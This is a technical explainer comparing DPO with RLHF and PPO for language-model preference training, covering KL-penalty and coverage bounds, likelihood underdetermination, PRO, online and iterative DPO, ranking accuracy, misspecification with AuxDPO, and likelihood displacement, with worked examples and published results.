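If the reward model is wrong about everything else, the second stage will favour the wrong policy, but the KL penalty still helps. Suppose policy B puts its 95% on a single response to which the reference policy gave one chance in a million. The KL divergence is then about 13, compared with 0.12 for policy A. Policy B generates that response almost every time, so the penalty applies to nearly every sample. The DPO loss is still 0.223, because offline DPO compares the policy with the reference policy only on the responses in the dataset.

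Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy. This is because the best policy must do at least as well on that objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty, and it can gain at most 2R in reward by moving away.

DPO has no such limit. The researchers show this with three possible responses, only two of which the reference policy ever generates. Suppose beta is 1 and DPO learns implicit rewards for those two that are each 0.01 too low. Each then has about 1% less probability than it should, and the missing 1% goes to the third response. The reference policy gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite, even though the implicit rewards were almost right wherever there was data.

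In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example with a single pair. The reference policy assigns probability 0.5 to each response in the pair and 0 to a third response. The DPO loss is at its lowest whenever the rejected response has probability zero, so a policy with 0.1 on the chosen response and 0.9 on the third minimises it. They also prove that the policies two-stage RLHF can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

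Both examples need a reference probability of exactly zero, which a real language model never gives to any text, so in practice the KL divergence would be large rather than infinite. The comparison also assumes that the reward model's scores have a limit and DPO's implicit rewards do not. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, while the ratio of two probabilities has no natural limit.

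The general result concerns coverage, meaning how well the reference policy's responses represent those that another policy might generate. The measure is the largest factor by which a policy raises any response's probability above the reference. DPO's guarantee requires this factor to be limited for every possible policy, while RLHF's requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so RLHF's guarantee is never worse. It may still be weak, because even a policy with a moderate KL divergence can make a few rare responses enormously more probable.

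### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem likelihood underdetermination. If the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount, the DPO loss stays the same, and once the gap between them is wide enough, the loss gives training little reason to raise either one again. They trace this to one part of the loss, which becomes visible when the loss is split in two. For a single pair with margin m:

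$$-\log\sigma(m)=\log 2-\frac{m}{2}+\mathrm{KL}\Big(\tfrac12\,\Big\|\,\sigma(m)\Big)$$

The KL divergence here is between two coin tosses, one fair and one that comes up heads with probability σ(m). The term −m/2 falls steadily as the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. The KL term is zero when the policy predicts a 50% preference and grows as the prediction moves away from 50%, so it pulls the margin back toward zero, its value under the reference policy.

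Guo and colleagues prove the same split for the average over all pairs of responses that some distribution μ might produce. Apart from a constant, the loss is:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\tfrac12\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The score s(y) is the probability that annotators prefer y to a random response from μ, minus one half. The part of the loss with s(y) uses the labels and acts on each response's own log-probability. The KL part, which Guo and colleagues call the regularizer, doesn't use the labels. When calculated over every pair of possible responses, it is zero only if the policy is identical to the reference policy, so it constrains the whole distribution. Ordinary DPO calculates it only for the pairs in the dataset, where it constrains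 the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so both can fall together without increasing it.

In the example, the KL term for the labelled pair is 0.223 under both policies. Treating everything else as one response gives two more pairs, and B is clearly worse once they are included. For the chosen response against everything else, the KL term is 0.09 under A and 0.46 under B. For the rejected response against everything else, it is 0.03 under A and 1.07 under B.

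Guo and colleagues then derive the form of the optimum with the full regularizer, assuming one exists. It multiplies the reference probabilities of all unlabelled responses by the same factor, those of responses that annotators favoured by a larger factor, and those of responses they disfavoured by a smaller one. In an example with one pair, the chosen response must gain probability, because it has the largest of the three factors and their average, weighted by the reference probabilities, must be 1.

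However, this solution sets the level by assuming that every unlabelled response is a tie. This default is cautious, but if all the other responses really had a reward of 3.46, policy B would be right and the full regularizer would steer training away from it.

Calculating the regularizer for every possible response is impossible, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unlabelled responses as one, much as the example does. The probability of this combined response is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. They call this method PRO. Since real responses are long and individually very improbable, the combined response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under any policy and an implicit reward of almost exactly 0. In effect, PRO compares each labelled response's implicit reward with zero as well as with its partner's.

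In the PRO paper's experiments, PRO did raise the probabilities of preferred responses. Pythia-6.9B was also trained on the Anthropic dialogue data, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the outputs. With DPO, responses became much longer during training and the win rate fell sharply, while both stayed steady with PRO. The paper interprets the growing length as a sign of likelihood underdetermination, but this evidence is indirect. Average response length also rose from 114 to 236 under KTO, a method that learns from single responses and shouldn't have the problem. The judge's instructions also called for conciseness, so longer responses were likely to lose for that reason alone.

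On Mistral-7B, with each method at its best beta, the pairwise version of PRO won 20.2% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, and DPO won 18.4%. Without the correction, DPO was slightly ahead. The largest difference was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where PRO scored 29.0 and DPO scored 19.2.

### DPO against PPO

These arguments suggest PPO should do better than DPO where the pairs cover the policy's responses poorly. Xu and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses missing from the dataset. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such responses improbable.

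They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons that record both helpfulness and safety. When the reference policy had been trained on a different dataset, only 55.4% of DPO's responses were safe. Fine-tuning the reference policy on safe responses from SafeRLHF before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% and 99.6% from the same two starting points, and its responses were also more helpful according to a separate evaluation model.

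On general dialogue the difference was smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. Rafailov and colleagues had found the opposite order for summaries. Tuning may partly explain the reversal. When Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model with a basic version of PPO on introductory programming problems, the share it solved within five attempts fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches, normalised rewards and a slowly moving reference policy, the share rose to 44.4%. A comparison of DPO with PPO therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers set up PPO.

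The most dramatic result comes from competition programming. After training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, DPO solved none of the test problems, and many of its outputs were meaningless code. The supervised model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%. The experiment shows that DPO can fail badly on a fixed dataset, but it isn't a fair test of two ways to use the same labels, because PPO learned directly from whether its programs passed the tests, not from a reward model fitted to pairs.

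Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the KL penalty more cleanly. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. Nobody labels or scores these samples, so any improvement must come from restraining what the policy generates. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and repeated each run with three random seeds.

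| Model | Method | Win rate according to GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

DPO had drifted further from the reference policy than necessary, and limiting that drift improved the summaries. HyPO still fell short of published results for PPO, so the penalty explains only part of PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better to new responses.

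### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Developers can also keep DPO's loss and replace the fixed dataset. In online or iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model or an automatic checker labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. The loss still depends only on differences, but the comparisons now include responses that the policy produces. If policy B generated new pairs, about 90% would consist of two responses from outside the original pair, and nearly 10% would pair an original response with an outside one. If the outside responses were worse, training on those mixed pairs would raise the probabilities of the original responses again.

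On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues started with the model fine-tuned on safe responses and trained it with DPO on its own newly labelled responses. Its safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, compared with 71.8% for DPO on the fixed dataset. Its responses were still much less helpful than PPO's. On the programming problems, DPO performed worse than the supervised model even with fresh pairs.

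A later, more systematic comparison had more favourable results. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same DPO loss and varied how often they updated the model that generated the responses. They labelled mathematics answers with an automatic checker and chat responses with a reward model. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

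| Training | Generating model updated | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The offline pairs also came from the model's own responses, but from before training began, so they became less relevant as the policy changed. Updating the generating model every 10 steps worked about as well as updating it at every step, and on mathematics even every 100 steps was enough. Online DPO also performed about as well as GRPO, so a ranking loss doesn't necessarily hurt performance when the pairs come from a recent version of the policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) adds that the kind of response pairs a model needs changes during training.

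Lanchantin and colleagues also observed that the log-probabilities of chosen responses did not fall substantially in their online and semi-online mathematics runs. Adding a loss term to keep them from falling did not help. This fits the idea that fresh pairs supply the missing comparisons, though the researchers did not test this directly. With fresh pairs, however, response lengths in mathematics could collapse unless the reference policy was updated too, and chat responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

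Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theory of why fresh pairs help. The first batch moves the policy somewhat closer to the best one, so the next batch covers the best policy's responses better and the policy learns more from it. In their mathematical model, the number of labels online DPO needs to bring the error down to ε grows with log(1/ε). For any method limited to pairs from the original policy, the number grows with 1/ε² in the worst case, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. The model is idealised in that it describes each response by fixed features and assumes the labels always follow the true preferences.

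But newness may not be the only reason for the improvement. In iterative DPO, a reward model usually labels the new pairs, which brings back the separate network that DPO removed and may add information about preferences. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate the two effects. They used one reward model to define the true preferences and a second, trained only on the original pairs, to label new responses. Iterative DPO therefore had no more information about preferences than offline DPO, but it still reached an average win rate of 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO.

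The second reward model predicted the true preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did, although both started from the same model and learned from the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues then trained DPO on the original pairs, mixing the reward model's predicted probabilities into the labels. This raised the win rate to 68.0% without any new responses. They call the result comparable to iterative DPO, but it closes only about half the gap to that method. A better reward model can explain that half, and the new responses used in iterative DPO may explain the rest.

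The same experiments show how much iterative DPO depends on accurate labels. When the researchers reversed 30% of the original labels, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. When they reversed 45%, offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO's fell to 11.3%, because each round trained the policy on new mistakes from a reward model that had learned almost nothing.

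## Does DPO rank the chosen response above the rejected one?

DPO often doesn't make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one, because the margin only measures how much their relative probability has changed from the reference policy.

### What a positive margin means

To find out which response is more probable after training, we can rearrange the formula for the margin m. Let c be the natural logarithm of the rejected response's probability divided by the chosen response's, both under the reference policy. Then:

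$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{m}{\beta}-c$$

The left side is positive when the policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. This happens when:

$$m>\beta c$$

If the reference policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, c is negative and any positive margin is enough. If it gives the rejected response the higher probability, the margin must be large enough to reverse that ranking. Here is an invented example with beta equal to 1.

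| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen divided by rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Trained | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

Training has tripled the probability of the chosen response and cut that of the rejected one by a quarter. The ratio of chosen to rejected probability has therefore quadrupled, so the margin is ln 4, or 1.386, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.223. But the rejected response is still 2.5 times as likely as the chosen one. The two would become equally likely at a margin of ln 10, or 2.303, where the loss is 0.095.

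Whether the trained policy should go that far depends on how many annotators prefer the chosen response. If 80% do, a margin of 1.386 already fits their labels best. Two-stage RLHF has the same optimum. Its best policy also multiplies the reference ratio of 0.1 by 4, giving 0.4. The ratio stays below 1 because the KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy that strongly favours the rejected response. With a beta of 0.5, the best policy would multiply the ratio by 16, making the chosen response 1.6 times as likely as the rejected one.

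Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, regard such cases as failures of DPO. They describe DPO as a ranking method whose target can be negative. In the example, the target for the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's is 1.386 − 2.303 = −0.916. They propose adding constraints to the RLHF objective to guarantee that the policy gives higher probability to the responses people prefer. These constraints change the goal as well as the method, since the unconstrained RLHF objective has the same negative target in the example.

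When each pair has only one label, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so in principle enough training would rank every chosen response above the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculate that the policy ranks a pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), with c defined as above. The table gives some values of this limit for β = 0.1.

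| Rejected minus chosen log-probability under the reference policy | Margin needed | Predicted preference at that margin | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |

Large gaps can arise from length alone, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a chosen response that is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log-probability about 21 lower. By the time the margin has grown enough to close a gap of 50, the pair's weight in the gradient is close to zero.

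### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They distinguish it from reward accuracy, which for a DPO model is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The trained policy's pair in the example counts as correct under reward accuracy but not under ranking accuracy.

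They measured the ranking accuracy of 16 openly available models on six preference datasets, using about 1,000 examples from each. They also calculated a length-normalised version, which replaces a response's probability with the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. These are the results for some of the models on the test pairs of Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Length-normalised |
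|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, pre-trained only | 46.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, after RLHF | 46.2% | 52.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, and with 1,000 pairs, chance could move each figure by about three percentage points. So none of the three models ranks these pairs detectably better after preference training. The unnormalised figures are below 50%, probably because annotators tend to choose longer responses, which have lower probabilities.

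This comparison is weak evidence of how DPO treats the pairs it trains on, because the developers may not have used this dataset. Chen and colleagues note that many of the models have no documented training data. High scores also don't always show that DPO improved the ranking. On a synthetic dataset, Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy was 95.1% after DPO, but it was already 94.3% before, and the much older GPT-2 scored 81.5% without any preference training.

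A low ranking accuracy could simply reflect the limit that the reference policy imposes. To estimate that limit, Chen and colleagues calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of annotators prefers the chosen response, the best policy satisfies:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

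With α at 0.8 and beta at 1, this multiplies the reference ratio by 4, as in the example. The calculation requires several annotators per pair, so they used a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and model responses in which several people judged each pair. They tried a range of beta values for each model, and the table shows the median of the resulting limits.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Best possible | Length-normalised accuracy | Best possible, length-normalised |
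|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

By this calculation, the reference policy explains only a small part of the shortfall. But the limits are probably too high. When all the annotators of a pair agreed, α was 1 and the formula gave an infinite ratio, so the researchers replaced 1 with a slightly lower value. A small group can easily be unanimous about a pair on which a hundred people would split 80 to 20. The formula then treats the preference as nearly certain and almost always counts the pair as one that perfect training would rank correctly.

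For more direct evidence, Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with the Anthropic dataset, using three random seeds for each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because margins grew on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out pairs was at its lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

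The hard-to-learn pairs were much longer than the easy ones, which generally had clearer labels. The difference in length fits the threshold above, since longer responses can have larger gaps in log-probability. The experiment uses only one dataset, but the threshold formula applies to any dataset.

For long responses, the order of the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses matters directly only if someone uses them to choose between given responses. Chen and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive responses sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference policy. However, sampling does not involve choosing between the two responses in a pair. Each long response has a tiny probability, so the policy will almost certainly produce neither word for word.

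The researchers don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either. They compared it with win rate, which they measured by having GPT-4 judge 500 responses. Early in training, the two rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The same happened when they varied the strength of the reference term in the loss. Training harder to rank every chosen response above the rejected one therefore might not produce better responses.

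### Contextual preference accuracy

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure closer to what DPO trains, called contextual preference accuracy. It is the probability that an annotator prefers the response with the higher ratio of policy probability to reference-policy probability. If the two responses have equal ratios, the pair counts as half correct.

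In the first example, the trained policy raised the chosen response's ratio from 0.1 to 0.4. If 80% of annotators prefer that response, the policy's contextual preference accuracy is 80%, but its ranking accuracy on the same pair is zero. No policy could exceed 80% on the first measure, because one in five annotators will disagree.

Wills and colleagues connect this measure to the loss. Let P be the policy's contextual preference accuracy and P* the highest possible. Let L be the policy's average loss over all the labels that annotators might give, and L* the lowest average loss that any predictor of preferences could reach. Then:

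$$P^*-P\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,(L-L^*)}$$

The proof starts with a single pair, where the true share of annotators who prefer one response is η and the policy predicts q. Accuracy suffers only if q is at 50% or on the wrong side of it. When q is on the wrong side, the shortfall is twice the distance between η and 50%, which is less than twice the distance between η and q. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance between η and q is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between two coin tosses with those probabilities. This KL divergence equals the excess loss on the pair. Combining these facts gives the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it.

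At the start of DPO training, every margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.500, so the excess loss is 0.193 and the bound allows a shortfall of up to 62 percentage points. The true shortfall is 30 points, because the policy gets 50% instead of 80%. If the excess loss falls to 0.005, the shortfall is at most 10 points. Halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

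Wills and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is well known for the logistic loss. Their contribution is to identify what it guarantees about a DPO policy. The guarantee is useful only if the policy can reach a loss close to L*. It is also hard to apply to a particular training run, because L* depends on how often annotators disagree, which can't be determined from a dataset with one label per pair. Wills and colleagues also caution that good contextual preference accuracy doesn't show that the policy's responses have improved, partly because both responses in a pair can lose probability.

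### A policy that learns the wrong order

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which the policy can't represent the reward behind the preferences closely enough. Training then reverses even the relative order that a positive margin is supposed to indicate.

There is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single trainable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to:

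$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1$$

At the start, θ is 0, each response has a probability of one third, and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. Response 3 always stays between them, so no value of θ can produce the correct order, which is 2, 1, 3.

The dataset contains 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3, and only 5 for each of the other two pairs. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so annotators prefer response 1 to response 3 in 73% of comparisons, response 2 to response 1 in 73%, and response 2 to response 3 in 88%.

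All three reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel out of the margins. With a beta of 1, which reproduces the published figures, the margins are θ for response 1 over response 3, −2θ for response 2 over response 1, and −θ for response 2 over response 3. The comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push θ up, and the others push it down. The loss is lowest at a θ of 0.40, where the policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32.

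Response 2 has the highest reward, but its probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.21. Response 1 is now more than twice as likely as response 2, although annotators prefer response 2. The average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.895, so DPO has made the policy worse.

This reversal happens because one parameter cannot fit three preferences at once. The reference policy didn't cause it, since it gave all three responses equal probability. Lack of data didn't either, since the calculation uses the true preference probabilities, without sampling error, and finds the exact minimum of the loss. The coverage problem that Song and colleagues studied doesn't arise here, because the reference policy gives every response a substantial probability.

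When Gopalan and colleagues used 10 comparisons for each pair instead, DPO arrived at probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31 and an average reward of 1.17. This result is easy to check. With equal counts, the derivative of the loss is zero when:

$$\sigma(2\theta)+\sigma(\theta)=0.694$$

The solution is a θ of about −0.43, which gives the published probabilities, and 0.21 × 1 + 0.48 × 2 = 1.17. Response 2 is now the most likely, as it should be, but the policy ranks response 3 above response 1, even though 73% of the time annotators prefer response 1. With the balanced dataset, the error has moved to a pair where it does less harm.

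### Why the number of comparisons matters

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the implicit rewards that come closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by the number of comparisons. They call this a weighted projection. In symbols, DPO chooses the policy that minimises:

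$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{predicted}}\big)$$

Here n is the number of comparisons for a pair, and the KL divergence is between the pair's true and predicted preference probabilities. If the policy can match every true preference probability, all the KL divergences can be zero at once, and the numbers of comparisons don't affect the result. Otherwise, lowering the error on one pair means raising it on another, and errors on pairs with more comparisons count for more.

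The table shows this for the two solutions.

| Preference | True | Predicted at θ = 0.40 | KL divergence | Predicted at θ = −0.43 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 3 | 73% | 60% | 0.038 | 40% | 0.232 |
| 2 over 1 | 73% | 31% | 0.374 | 70% | 0.002 |
| 2 over 3 | 88% | 40% | 0.500 | 60% | 0.188 |

If responses 1 and 3 are compared 50 times and every other pair 5 times, the weighted total is 6.3 at θ = 0.40 and 12.5 at θ = −0.43, so DPO selects the policy with the lower average reward. If every pair is compared 10 times, the totals are 9.1 and 4.2, and DPO selects the better policy.

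Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model is flexible enough. A reward model with a separate output for each response would learn the true reward differences from either dataset. The second stage would then search for the θ that best balances reward against the KL penalty. With a beta of 1, that θ is about −1.0, and the average reward is 1.42. As long as the rewards are correct, this stage can't reduce the average reward below its starting value, because the KL penalty is zero at the reference policy.

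A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so its implicit rewards still can't take every combination of values. Gopalan and colleagues don't measure how large the resulting error is in a real model. The example proves that DPO can reverse a preference even with perfect data, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

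Real datasets also rarely repeat the same comparison 50 times, but how often each kind of comparison appears could matter. For example, if most pairs differ in tone and only a few differ in accuracy, a model that can't fit both may learn the preferences about tone rather than those about accuracy.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds an extra trainable number, δ, to the implicit reward of each response during training. The margin becomes:

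$$m_{\mathrm{Aux}}=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)$$

These offsets account for the part of the true rewards that the policy can't represent. Developers discard them after training and keep only the policy. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not affect a small step of two-stage RLHF away from the reference policy.

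In the three-response example, this means responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset. At the start, a small increase in θ raises the probability of response 1 by as much as it lowers that of response 2, so adding the same reward to both gives no reason to change θ in either direction. A small change in θ leaves the probability of response 3 almost unchanged, so its offset can take any value.

Under this restriction, AuxDPO can fit the true rewards exactly:

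| Response | Implicit reward at θ = −0.5 | Offset | Sum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits a constant shared by all three implicit rewards, which cancels in every margin. Since every preference now fits, the number of comparisons no longer matters. AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 with either dataset, and the average reward is 1.20.

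This is better than DPO in both cases but less than the 1.42 that RLHF would reach. AuxDPO restricts the offsets using the policy's behaviour at its starting point, so it is guaranteed to find the RLHF solution only when beta is large enough to keep the policy near that point. With a beta of 1, the best policy is too far from the starting point for this approximation to be accurate.

For a language model, AuxDPO stores two offsets per training pair and penalises them when they break the restriction, which it checks approximately within each batch. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models. In the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest. In the cross-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preference pairs, and tested on other data. They measured ranking accuracy, which is how often the model scored the chosen response above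 the rejected one, rather than the sign of the margin. The figures below are percentage changes from the starting model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses.

| Model | In-domain, DPO | In-domain, AuxDPO | Cross-domain, DPO | Cross-domain, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

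AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that the researchers turned into preference pairs. In one of them, IPO, a DPO variant that aims for a fixed margin, did better than AuxDPO.

They also checked the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated to the MMLU-Pro questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly. Cross-domain training raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history. Accuracy in history fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO. These results are more informative than the pair rankings because they are based on what the model generates.

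Whether AuxDPO works for the reason its theory gives is less clear. When the researchers trained only a small part of each model, AuxDPO did much better than DPO, which fits the idea that DPO does worse when a policy can represent fewer preferences. But the offsets could also absorb mistaken or unusual labels, which would help even if the policy could represent the true rewards perfectly. The experiments don't separate these explanations. AuxDPO also needs more memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the GPUs reserved about 81 GiB each, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

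### Preferences that no single reward can express

In the three-response example, true rewards existed, but the policy was too limited to represent them. Sometimes no true rewards exist. Wills and colleagues use a condition on groups of three responses to distinguish this problem from limited model capacity.

Write f(A, B) for the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B, which is the logarithm of the probability that they prefer A divided by the probability that they prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this equals the reward of A minus the reward of B. Adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses therefore cancels every reward:

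$$f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A)=(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every three responses to a prompt, some set of rewards reproduces all the preferences.

Cyclic preferences break this condition, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 70% of the time. The log-odds of a 70% preference are 0.847, so the sum around the triangle is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847, not zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators with the first two preferences would prefer A to C 84% of the time.

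If the dataset contains equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting rewards predict preferences of 64%, 64% and 76%. The order is still correct, so contextual preference accuracy is unaffected, but the average loss stays about 0.008 above its minimum. If annotators instead preferred C to A 70% of the time, the best-fitting rewards would all be equal. Training would not favour any of the three responses, and the policy's contextual preference accuracy would be 50% when 70% was possible.

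A larger model doesn't help in either case. Wills and colleagues prove that increasing a network's size can remove the error from limited capacity, but not the error from the triangles. When the network's scores are bounded and no preference is too close to 0% or 100%, the excess loss can't fall below an amount proportional to the average squared sum around a triangle. A separate reward model has the same limit, because it also gives each response a single number. Wills and colleagues leave estimating these sums from real preference data to future work, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss in practice comes from the triangles.

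## Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never"

After training, a policy can rank the chosen response above the rejected one and still generate the chosen response less often than before. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss decreases. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, for example if they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

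Other researchers had blamed displacement on models with too little capacity, training with many pairs at once, responses with many tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment without most of these causes.

### One prompt and one-token answers

Each prompt presented a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. The answer was a single token, such as "Yes", "No" or "Never". The researchers first fine-tuned each model for one epoch to give such answers to 1,000 prompts. They then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt for 100 steps, with a beta of 0.1. For each pair of answers, they made ten runs with different prompts and discarded any in which the loss rose, which left at least five.

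The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs, and some of the tokens that gained.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
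| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

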